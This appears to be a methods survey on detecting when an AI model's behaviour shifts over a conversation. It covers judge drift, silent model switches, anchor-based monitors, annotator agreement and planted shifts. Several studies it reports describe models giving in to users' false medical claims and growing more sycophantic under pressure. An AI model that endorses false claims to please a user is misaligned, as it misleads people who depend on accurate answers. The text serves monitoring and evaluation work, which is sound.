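Some multi-turn studies don't model turn number. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five open-weight models accepted a false medical claim. The user made the claim either with the question or after the model had first answered correctly. The second setting, called "multi-turn", has only two turns, so the results can't show the shape of a longer trajectory.

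Across 500 questions and 1.2 million trials, models accepted the claim in 6.99% of eligible two-turn trials and 2.53% of single-turn ones. Ping and colleagues fitted mixed-effects logistic regressions with a random intercept for each question and each model. In the two-turn setting, the odds were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Fake evidence had opposite effects in the two settings:

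| Fake evidence, compared with none | Odds ratio, single-turn | Odds ratio, two-turn |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Several sources | 2.04 | 0.49 |

Questions differed more than models did. In the two-turn setting, a question one standard deviation above average had 16 times the odds of an average question, compared with 5.6 times for a model, although the second figure is imprecise because there were only five models. The variation among questions is a strong reason to give each one its own intercept in a growth curve.

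These differences also affect how to read the coefficients. In a combined regression, the odds without fake evidence were about 14 times as high in the two-turn setting, but the raw rates, 8.69% and 1.99%, give an odds ratio of only 4.7. One reason is that the regression compares the settings for the same question and model, while the raw rates average over very different questions, which pulls an odds ratio toward 1. Averaging also flattens turn slopes, so a logistic growth curve for a typical conversation is usually steeper than the average curve.

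Two other studies make similar comparisons. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) includes the turn setting as a factor in a mixed-effects logistic regression. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) models the gap between the first and last rounds of a dialogue. Such a gap shows how much behavior differed, but steady drift, a jump at turn 3, or a jump at turn 15 could each produce it.

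## Telling changes in the model from changes in the user or the scorer

Scores can shift enough to raise an alarm even when the model is behaving as it did before. The user may have started making harder requests, the provider may have swapped the model, a tool may have broken, or the judge may have started grading differently. To tell these causes apart, the analyst can score the user's messages, replay them without the earlier conversation, check which model version wrote each reply, and rescore a fixed set of replies.

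### Scoring the user's turns

If the user's messages change shortly before the replies do, the user may be the source of the shift. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, scored both sides of conversations that 530 people from 52 countries held with four models. GPT-4o also played each participant in a parallel set of simulated conversations. A judge model rated every user message and every reply from 1 to 10 for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) and for relationship-seeking (treating the other party as a social peer).

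They then fitted a *cross-lagged* model, which predicts each side's score from the other side's latest score and its own previous one. If $U_t$ is the user's score in round $t$ and $M_t$ is the score of the reply, the two equations are

$$U_t = a_1 + b_1 M_{t-1} + c_1 U_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad M_t = a_2 + b_2 U_t + c_2 M_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

The user writes first in each round, so the second equation uses the user's score from the same round. Both equations also include an intercept for each participant and a term for which model replied. The analysis covered two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and conversations with at least three user messages. This left 486 participants, with 6,784 observations from human conversations and 6,767 from simulated ones.

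| Score | Users | Model to user ($b_1$) | User to model ($b_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Human | 0.057 | 0.151 |
| Sycophancy | Simulated | 0.057 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking | Human | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| Relationship-seeking | Simulated | −0.016 | −0.084 |

All of these differ significantly from zero except −0.016. Kirk and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mutually reinforcing in human conversations, but the effects are small. The model's own previous sycophancy score had a coefficient of 0.39, so if a user became three points more sycophantic and stayed that way, the model's predicted score would settle only about 0.7 points higher.

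These coefficients don't establish cause, because something else may affect both the user and the model. If a conversation turns to a painful breakup, both may become warmer for several rounds. The user's score will then predict the next reply's score even if the model is responding only to the topic. Controlling for each side's previous score doesn't fully solve this, because one noisy score is a poor measure of how warm the conversation already was. The judge also saw the conversation up to the message it was rating, so a gushing user message could have raised its rating of the reply.

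The simulated conversations give another reason for caution, because the user-to-model coefficient changed sign even though the same two models wrote the replies. Either a user's sycophancy has a different effect at the much higher levels of simulated users, or the score partly reflects other differences between the messages.

### Replaying the user's messages

The regression can't test whether late requests are simply harder, but the analyst can do so by sending one to the same model in a new conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) used this check on conversations in which a model had first answered correctly and later adopted a false claim. Each model got the same final question with the full history or with none. One model answered correctly in 41 of 46 cases without the history but in only 16 of 46 with it, so the questions weren't too hard for it. For two other models, the history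 made little difference (30 against 32 correct out of 34, and 27 against 29 out of 31). The final question told the models to disregard earlier claims, so the history may matter more when the user gives no such instruction.

A late message often makes no sense on its own. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives the example of a user who adds a budget, rejects an assumption and ends with "Which one would you choose?" The paper tests whether a summary of the relevant earlier turns can replace the full history. A model writes the summary without seeing the final message, so it can't tailor it to the question.

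The analyst can also replay all the user's messages in order and let the model write new replies. If the endorsement rate rises at the same point in most replays, the user's messages are enough to produce the shift. If it rises in only a few, the shift probably depended on something in the original replies, such as an early concession that the model rarely makes. The replay becomes less realistic as it goes on, because the user wrote the later messages in response to different replies.

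*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tests the effect of the model's own replies by keeping the recorded user messages and editing only the model's earlier replies. Replacing those replies with neutral text improved performance by 0.069 when the replacements were short and by 0.068 when they matched the original length, so the gain didn't come from a shorter history. The study also reran some conversations without edits, because generating an answer again can change its score by chance.

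### Switching models partway through

Version records show whether a shift in behavior coincides with a recorded change. They should cover the system prompt, decoding settings and tools as well as the model, because *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that a new prompt or setting can substantially change the replies of an unchanged model. In an agent transcript, a search tool that starts returning errors can have the same effect.

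A switch at the right turn still may not have caused the shift. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much switches matter. One model, $A$, wrote every reply except the last, and another, $B$, wrote the last one. They compared the result with a run in which $B$ wrote the whole conversation:

$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \text{mean of } \left(s_{A\to B} - s_{B\to B}\right),$$

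where $s$ is the score and each subtraction uses the same task. Nine models gave 72 ordered pairs, and each pair worked through 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. CoQA asks ten questions about a passage and scores the last answer by its word overlap with a reference (F1). Multi-IF adds instructions over three turns and counts a conversation as a success only if the model follows all of them. These are some of the largest effects:

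| Benchmark | First model | Last model | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.5 points |
| CoQA | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | +4.2 points |
| CoQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 72B | +3.2 points |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 points |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 points |
| Multi-IF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 points |

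At the 5% level, 16 of the 72 switches had a significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, compared with the three or four expected by chance on each. Switching helped in 9 of the 16 cases on CoQA and 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF.

The gains on Multi-IF could have two causes other than a better reply from the last model. The score also reflects how well the first model followed the earlier instructions, so a stronger first model can raise it directly. All eight comparisons for a given last model also share one no-switch run, so if that run scored low by chance, every switch to that model looks helpful. GPT-5-nano scored 6 to 13 points higher after every other model, which fits both explanations.

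Switches earlier in a task can matter more. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched coding agents between a cheap and a strong model partway through a task. When the strong model took over, the success rate rose by 47% of the gap between the two models for a Claude pair and 36% for a GPT pair. When the cheap model took over, it kept 50% of the strong model's advantage for the Claude pair and 79% for the GPT pair. A switch can therefore change scores by much less than the difference between the models would suggest.

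### Switches without a record

Providers don't always disclose when they switch models, and the conversation history makes a switch hard to detect from the text. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up its style. A text classifier could tell that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wasn't Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. Comparing long conversations with fresh ones falsely indicated a switch when the model hadn't changed. In a test that asked for random numbers, this happened in 28% of long sessions with Sonnet and in all of those with Gemma 3 27B.

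Tian's solution is to send the same history to the official model four times and rank the suspect reply among the four new ones by how closely it resembles that model's writing. If the same model wrote all five, every rank is equally likely. Combining the ranks from four turns caught 81% of switched sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. The new replies must be collected soon after the suspect one. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 Sonnet sessions.

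An analyst can also test a model regularly to catch changes its provider makes without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this by requesting a single token and tracking its average log probability. Their test can detect one step of additional training, but it works only if the provider returns token probabilities.

### Rescoring fixed replies

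If a judge's error rates change, its scores can shift even when the model's behavior hasn't. This can happen, for example, when the provider updates the judge between two turns of a live conversation. Rescoring old replies with the current judge reveals such a change, because the replies are the same.

An analyst comparing two versions of a judge should check the distribution of scores as well as the average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored research proposals with successive versions of three judges. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation, which an analyst could partly correct with an offset. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no correction can recover the lost distinctions between them. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 judge calls on fixed items to identify the kind of change. The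 items should resemble the replies under study, because the measured shift can depend on which items are used. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on specially chosen items, but by only 0.11 on a wider set.

A judge's scores may also shift as the history in its prompt grows, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) isolated the effect of history by keeping the replies fixed and swapping the history that the judge saw. This moved the average score by 0.16, compared with a gap of 0.49 between stronger and weaker replies. An analyst can run a similar check by rescoring late replies with less of the history visible.

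### A test for judge drift

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor for determining whether a drop in scores comes from the system or the judge. It is designed for separate evaluations over time, such as a company's daily sample of chatbot replies, not for the turns of one conversation.

Before monitoring starts, people rate 200 *anchor* items. After every five new items in the stream, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. The anchors and their human ratings stay the same even if the product gets worse, so only a change in the judge can systematically shift the judge's scores on them.

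The monitor runs two sequential tests, both based on e-processes (the betting scores described earlier). The system test bets that the average score for some topic and quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. It uses a cheap judge on every item and a strong judge on 30% of them. The anchor test follows the gap between the strong judge's score $y_i$ and the human rating $h_i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

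$$g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2}, \qquad E_n = \prod_{i \le n}\left(1 \pm \lambda_i (q_0 - g_i)\right).$$

Here $q_0$ is the average of $g$ at the start, and the stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier anchor scores. The plus sign is a bet that the judge has become harsher, and the minus sign is a bet that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor has an expected value of 1. Five quality ratings and two directions give ten such products. Raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%.

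A harsher judge also lowers the ordinary scores, so it can trigger the system test before the anchor test has enough data. The monitor therefore waits for $W$ more items after a system alarm:

- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the system test or within $W$ items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the system test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't do so in time, the verdict is "system".
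- If neither raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".

Li tested this on two datasets, HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) and TL;DR (summaries). Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 items, with any change at item 300. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and was slightly more lenient. In another, the judge stayed the same but got a stricter prompt. The table compares three tests on the same anchor scores, with HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second:

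| Test | False alarms | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's anchor test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test, uncorrected | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The rolling test applied a 5% significance test after every anchor score, without correcting for repeated testing. It raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of unchanged streams, so its alarms are weak evidence that the judge has changed.

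Attribution was harder than detection. With the stricter prompt and a wait of 50 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and 5 of 120 TL;DR streams. A wait of 300 items reduced these errors to 10 and 0. In half of these streams the system had also gotten worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too, so a "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a decline in the system. When only the system had gotten worse, the monitor correctly attributed the change to it in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams.

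The monitor never attributed the more lenient judge's scores to a change in the system, partly because the system test detects only falling scores. The number of anchors also affects attribution. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams in which Li had artificially made only the judge harsher.

### Using anchors within one conversation

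The anchor test took a median of 120 to 555 items to detect a change in the judge. At Li's rate, a 20-turn conversation would include only four anchor scores. But rescoring anchors doesn't use up turns, so an analyst can rescore the whole set as soon as an alarm sounds. If the differences between the anchors' old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, rescoring 100 anchors estimates the average change with a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.07.

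The anchors would have to include replies from late in conversations, with their histories and human ratings, because a new judge might differ from the old one only on long inputs. The system test would need a baseline for each turn and much more evidence per turn than one score, which sampling several replies at each turn could provide.

### A decision path for one alarm

Suppose a CUSUM with a threshold of 4 raises an alarm at turn 16 of the invented transcript. The CUSUM's last reset suggests that the change came after turn 11. The analyst checks the judge first, because the other checks rely on the judge's scores.

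1. Rescore all 16 replies with one fixed version of the judge, and rescore 100 anchors. If the anchors have moved or the alarm disappears, the judge is at least part of the cause. The analyst should then correct the scores and continue if an alarm remains. Suppose here that the anchors haven't moved and the alarm remains.
2. Compare the version records before and after turn 11. If the model, prompt, settings or tools changed, sample 20 replies from the old and new set-ups after the same history. A clear difference points to the switch. Suppose the records show no change and Tian's test finds no sign of a hidden one.
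3. Score the user's messages. If the false claims became more convincing or the user began to push back around turn 11, the user is a possible source. Suppose the claims are equally convincing throughout, but the user started pushing back at turn 10.
4. Send the claim from turn 16 to the model 20 times in a fresh context, with any information needed to understand it, and 20 times after the real history.

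| Endorsements, fresh context | Endorsements, real history | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | The request itself |
| 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | The earlier conversation |
| 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Chance, or a model that has changed since |

Suppose endorsements rise from 4 in 20 replies to 14 in 20. The analyst then samples replies after three edited versions of the conversation history. If the rate falls back to about 4 in 20 when the pushback is removed, the model is giving in to pressure. If it falls when neutral text replaces the model's own endorsements, the model is continuing its earlier answers. If filler text of the same length also produces about 14 endorsements, length alone can explain the rise.

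## Checking detectors against human judgments

A detector can only show that the scores changed. To learn whether it catches shifts people would notice in a transcript, the analyst needs human labels that don't depend on the detector.

### What to ask annotators

The labeling form should have separate questions for whether the model's behavior shifted, after which turn the shift began, and whether the shift matters. Suppose a model becomes more informal after turn 5. If the form covers only problems, most annotators will leave this shift out, and a detector's correct detection of it will appear to be a false alarm.

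People may agree less about the consequences of an event than about whether it happened. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asked three people to mark errors in 50 failed runs by AI agents. They then judged whether the agent had repaired each error, relied on it or never used it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.54 on which steps contained errors and 0.38 on what became of the errors that hadn't caused the failure.

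The form must also allow the answer "no shift". The guidelines in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tell annotators to pick a responsible agent even if none made an obvious mistake. That may suit runs that ended in failure, but a similar rule for ordinary conversations would lead annotators to mark shifts that didn't happen.

The instructions should define the behavior with examples, including borderline ones. "Yes, stoplights weigh the cars" endorses a false claim, while "I can see why people think so" doesn't. They should also explain whether a single lapse counts as a change, since the first endorsement in the invented transcript comes well before the lasting change.

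Annotators' standards can shift too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a coder labeled whether people were thinking aloud in their messages. Agreement with a panel of three models was 0.40 on the first 65 messages and 0.67 on the next 85. When the coder relabeled the first 65 without seeing the earlier labels, the new labels agreed with the old ones at only 0.40. Showing annotators the transcripts in random order keeps such a shift from looking like a difference between groups of conversations, and repeating a few transcripts shows how large the shift is.

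Several annotators should label each conversation, and the analyst should keep all their answers, not just the majority's. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement about the cause of a failure as information instead of noise. If annotators split between turns 8 and 12, the transcript may have no sharp boundary, and the analyst shouldn't penalize a detector for choosing either turn.

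### Hiding the detector's output

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 people labeled the themes of quotes from community discussions. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model didn't work faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. When the researchers evaluated the models against the resulting labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

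An annotator who sees an alarm at turn 16 will probably look for a shift near turn 16, which would make the detector seem more accurate than it is. Asking people to correct the detector's output doesn't fully solve this, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency to underreport errors in AI-generated labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) uses a better procedure, in which annotators see the model's labels only after recording their own.

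### Reading to the end or turn by turn

Someone who has read the whole transcript has the same advantage as a hidden Markov model that uses later turns. In the invented transcript, only a reader who knows that many more endorsements follow would see the ones at turns 12 and 13 as the start of a lasting change.

Labels made in hindsight make an online detector look late. Suppose whole-transcript readers put the change after turn 11, turn-by-turn readers first report a shift at turn 15, and the CUSUM alarm comes at turn 16. The detector is five turns behind the whole-transcript labels but only one turn behind people who had the same information. The analyst can get both comparisons by randomly assigning annotators to the two formats. The turn-by-turn group answers after every turn and can't revise earlier answers.

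Labels from judge models can also reflect hindsight. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, a judge model reads the whole conversation and identifies its turning points before it labels individual turns. Labels like these suit offline detection better than online detection.

Annotators may also mark the turn where a problem becomes visible instead of the turn where it began. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. Four judge models had marked the first mistake in each run. At 64 of the 95 distinct steps they marked, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop. A person with a software background labeled 30 of the runs, and the agent's chance of success didn't drop at 5 of the 10 labels the researchers tested.

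The restarts give only a rough measure of each step. With 16 restarts on each side, a true drop from 55% to 45% would fail to show up about a third of the time, so some of these labels may have been right. An analyst can similarly test a labeled behavioral shift by resampling replies before and after it.

### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who rarely report a shift will agree on most conversations even if they never pick the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

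$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement. The expected share, $p_e$, is what would result if each annotator gave the same number of "yes" answers but distributed them at random.

Suppose two people agree on 90 of 100 conversations. If each reports a shift in 50 of them, the agreement expected by chance is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each reports a shift in only 10, the expected agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. A kappa from a sample rich in shifts therefore isn't comparable with one from ordinary traffic, and the analyst should always report kappa with the share of conversations in which each person reported a shift.

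Kappa also falls when annotators apply different standards. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a majority of annotators rated 82% of user messages as natural, but kappa was 0.06. Individual annotators rated from 12% to 100% of the messages as natural. An annotator who gives every item the same label has a kappa of zero with anyone whose labels vary, however often the two agree.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. It also lets the analyst decide how much each disagreement counts:

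$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same conversation, and $D_e$ is the average between labels drawn from all conversations. For the turn at which a shift began, the disagreement can be the squared difference in turns. Suppose two annotators date the shifts in four conversations to turns 5 and 5, 11 and 12, 8 and 8, and 16 and 15. Alpha is then 0.99. If any difference counts as complete disagreement, alpha is only 0.46.

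Agreement about location can be overstated if the analyst leaves out the hard cases. Qi and colleagues had three people mark the step responsible for the failure in each of 110 long coding runs. They dropped the 24 runs in which no two people chose the same step, and pairwise agreement on the remaining 86 was 67%. Including the other 24 would lower it to 52%.

### Matching alarms to labels

Precision is the share of alarms that match a labeled shift, and recall is the share of labeled shifts that an alarm matches. Both depend on the tolerance, which is the largest gap allowed between an alarm and the label it matches. If a human labels a shift at turn 11 and the detector raises an alarm at turn 16, the alarm matches under a tolerance of five turns but not under a tolerance of three. Each label should match at most one alarm, so that repeated alarms don't count as several successes.

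A tolerance of five turns is wide for a short conversation. The window from turn 6 to turn 16 covers 11 of the 20 turns, so an alarm at a random turn would count as a hit 55% of the time. A window that extends in both directions also counts an alarm at turn 8 as a hit, even though nothing had changed by then. For online detection, the window should start at the first shifted turn.

Segment overlap, the number of turns two segments share divided by the number in at least one of them, measures agreement without a hard cutoff. *BenchTrace* (2026) adds a cutoff, treating failures marked by two AI annotators as the same if their overlap is at least 0.5. To compare whole segmentations, the *covering* score takes each human segment's best overlap with any detector segment and averages these, weighted by the human segment's length. If the human splits a 20-turn transcript after turn 11 and the detector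 splits it after turn 16, the best overlaps are 11/16 and 4/9, and the score is 0.58. A detector that reported no change would score 0.51.

However, an online alarm isn't an estimate of when the change began. CUSUM's last reset provides that estimate, and it puts the change after turn 11, which would give a perfect covering score. The analyst should use overlap to evaluate the estimate and delay to evaluate the alarm, and report the number of missed shifts along with the average delay. The analyst should also state whether a label marks the last turn before the change or the first one after it, because mixing the two conventions changes every delay by one turn.

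### A benchmark with human labels

van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, provide a good model for this kind of study, although they used numerical series instead of transcripts. They collected 37 real series, such as oil prices and river levels, with an average length of about 330 observations. Eight data scientists and machine learning researchers did the labeling, five for each series. They first practiced on simulated examples. The plots had no names, dates or values that could reveal what a series measured, and a reminder on every page told annotators that there might be no change.

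The researchers compared each annotator with the other four. The median covering score was about 0.8, and the median F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, was about 0.9 with a tolerance of five observations.

They then tested existing methods with default settings and with the best settings for each series, which an analyst couldn't identify without the labels. These are some of the results for series with one variable:

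| Method | Covering, default | F1, default | Covering, best settings | F1, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| PELT | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Energy distance | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Kernel method | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Never declaring a change | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

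With default settings, no method did significantly better than never declaring a change, and many found too many changes. The F1 formula also favors inaction, because it counts the start of every series as a change point to avoid dividing by zero. A method that never declares a change therefore has perfect precision. On a series with one real change, that method has a recall of one half and an F1 of 0.67. By the same formula, the CUSUM alarm at turn 16 has an F1 of only 0.5 with a tolerance of three turns. Any evaluation should include a detector that never raises an alarm, as a baseline for the other scores.

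Agreement can be lower on other data. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), eleven annotators labeled 174 series of software performance measurements. Their average F1 against each other was 0.76, and in 30% of cases they were unsure or unable to tell a change from noise. The number of "true" changes also depends heavily on how many annotators must agree. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) reports 3,286 change points marked by at least two annotators, but only 618 marked by at least five.

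In all three studies, people judged series of numbers. For transcripts, annotators should read the conversation itself, because a plot of the scores would hide any mistakes the judge model made.

### Estimating how many shifts the detector missed

Reviewing only the alarms can't reveal missed shifts. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 60% of them, or 300. They also read a random sample of 300 from the 9,500 unflagged conversations and find shifts in 6. That rate of 2% implies about 190 missed shifts, so the estimated recall is

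$$\frac{300}{300 + 190} = 0.61.$$

This estimate depends on six conversations. The 95% interval for the rate of shifts among unflagged conversations is 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 70 to 409 missed shifts. Recall could therefore be between 42% and 81%. Reading 1,200 unflagged conversations and finding 24 shifts would give the same estimate with a recall interval of about 52% to 71%.

Sampling more heavily from conversations that almost raised an alarm can reduce the amount of reading needed to estimate how many shifts the detector missed. Suppose 152 of the 190 missed shifts are among the 1,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reading 116 of those and 184 of the other 8,500 would make the estimate more precise by about as much as doubling the random sample. The analyst must then estimate the number of misses in each group separately and add the results.

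When shifts are rare, reviewers' mistakes can greatly affect estimated recall. If reviewers wrongly report a shift in 1% of normal conversations, about three of the six apparent misses are the reviewers' errors, and the true recall is closer to 76%. A second group of reviewers should check all six, and some of the conversations in which the first group found no shift.

Precision measured on one sample may not hold on another. Luo and Laban asked two annotators whether a client model had taken on its partner's role at any point in a conversation. Without seeing the judge model's verdicts, they agreed on 92% of 200 conversations (kappa 0.72). Against their labels, the judge had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.86.

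The published figures match a sample of 50 conversations, with 37 correct detections, 1 false one, 6 misses and 6 correct rejections. If those counts are right, 86% of the conversations contained the behavior. If only 5% had contained it and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been 24%. Each label covers a whole conversation, so the labels can't be used to measure how quickly a detector reacts.

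### Transcripts with human labels of when behavior changed

Few datasets have human labels for the turn at which a model's behavior changed. *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that sounds suitable. It contains 15,727 six-turn conversations in which a user asks for revisions to a text such as an email or a tweet, and each turn has a "drift" label.

GPT-5-nano generated the drift labels, and three people checked them in a subset of 850 conversations, correcting any they thought were wrong. On the 175 conversations that all three checked, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for drift and 0.78 for its direction, formal or casual. Their agreement may have been higher because they all started from the same machine-generated labels. The researchers used simulated personas only for a separate set of preferences between replies, not for the drift labels.

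The drift label records whether the user asked for a change of tone, so a detector could find most of these turns from the user's messages alone. The labels don't show whether it could find a shift that nobody requested.

The human labels closest to regime changes come from failed agent runs, in which annotators marked the step that caused the failure. Qi and colleagues labeled 486 such runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) covers multi-agent systems, and *CodeTracer* (2026) covers coding agents. *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue* (2021) provides older labels for topic changes in conversations between people.

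| Source | What people marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, tool use | Step responsible for the failure | Kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Step responsible for the failure | Kappa 0.67, without the 24 dropped runs |
| *CodeTracer* | Step responsible for the failure | Kappa 0.73 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Step where the failure began | Alpha 0.64, before discussion |
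| *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue* | Changes of topic | Kappa 0.64, on five conversations |

The 0.91 figure may be too high, because Qi and colleagues showed annotators suggestions from three models. One model's suggestions matched the final labels in 77% of the tool-use runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels that people finalized from a model's draft, which raises the same concern.

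*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) usefully separates the start of a problem from its discovery. Annotators marked both the step that caused a failure and the step at which the agent first recognized it. The published kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 measure agreement on whether the agent completed its task, not on where either step occurred.

Even an accurate failure label marks a single mistake, which may not start a new regime. An agent can make one fatal error and otherwise behave as before.

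### Agreement between judge models

When human labels are scarce, researchers often compare two judge models instead. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 rescore 190 answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored for assistant manner on their 0-to-3 scale. The two judges gave the same score to 61% of the answers and were within one point on 94%. Kappa was 0.42 and the rank correlation was 0.75. Kappa is lower partly because it counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement, while rank correlation depends only on how each judge orders the answers.

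Neither figure shows that people would agree with the judges, because judge models often make the same mistakes. Two judges can also agree when the sample is unrepresentative. With five answers per condition, both found that DeepSeek V3 kept more of its assistant manner, by a full point, after a real coding session than after filler text. With 125 answers per condition, collected through a different provider, both found the opposite, by 0.44 and 0.54 points.

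### Showing users a model's activations

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a display of a model's internal state helps people judge its behavior. In two sessions, 246 participants each chatted with Llama 3.1 8B for ten minutes. In the second session, one group saw no display, another saw a chart calculated once from the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message, along with the history of each trait. Participants then rated the model on six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy.

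The two groups with a display made smaller errors than the group without one, by about a third of a standard deviation ($d = -0.36$). The updating display also did better than the fixed one ($d = -0.32$, $p = 0.037$). Only the people without a display became more confident that they could predict the model.

The researchers measured error against the average activation scores, the same scores that the updating display showed. The study therefore shows that people can use the display to estimate those scores, but not that they judge the model's replies more accurately. One participant read the replies, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest empathy rating. The researchers counted this as a large error because the activation score was negative throughout.

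To validate the scores, the researchers checked that they rose when system prompts called for more of a trait. Human ratings of the replies would be a more relevant test. Participants also gave only one overall rating per trait after each conversation, so the study can't show whether the display helps people notice when a shift begins.

### Planted shifts

An analyst can create shifts at known times, for example by changing a hidden system prompt after turn 10 so that the model starts endorsing false claims. This makes it easy to measure a detector's recall and delay on thousands of conversations. Some conversations should get a harmless prompt change at the same point, to check that the detector responds to the behavior and not just to the prompt change. People should also read a sample, because a model may not follow the new instruction, or may follow it only several turns later.

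Planted shifts can also test annotators. Van den Burg and Williams hid five simulated series among the real ones. All the annotators correctly marked no change in the one series without a change. In two of the others, all five people placed the change within three observations of its true position. In a series with a repeating pattern, two of the five missed the change.

A detector that works on planted shifts may not work on natural ones. Van den Burg and Williams point out that simulated data favor methods whose assumptions match the simulation. A new system prompt typically changes behavior abruptly, while pressure from a user may change it gradually. The prompt may also make replies shorter or alter their wording, which could affect a judge model's ratings.

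Detection also depends on the size of the shift. The CUSUM with a threshold of 4 catches 88% of ten-turn shifts when the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7, but only 27% when it rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Planting shifts of several sizes shows where a detector starts to fail, but learning how large natural shifts usually are requires labels on real conversations.
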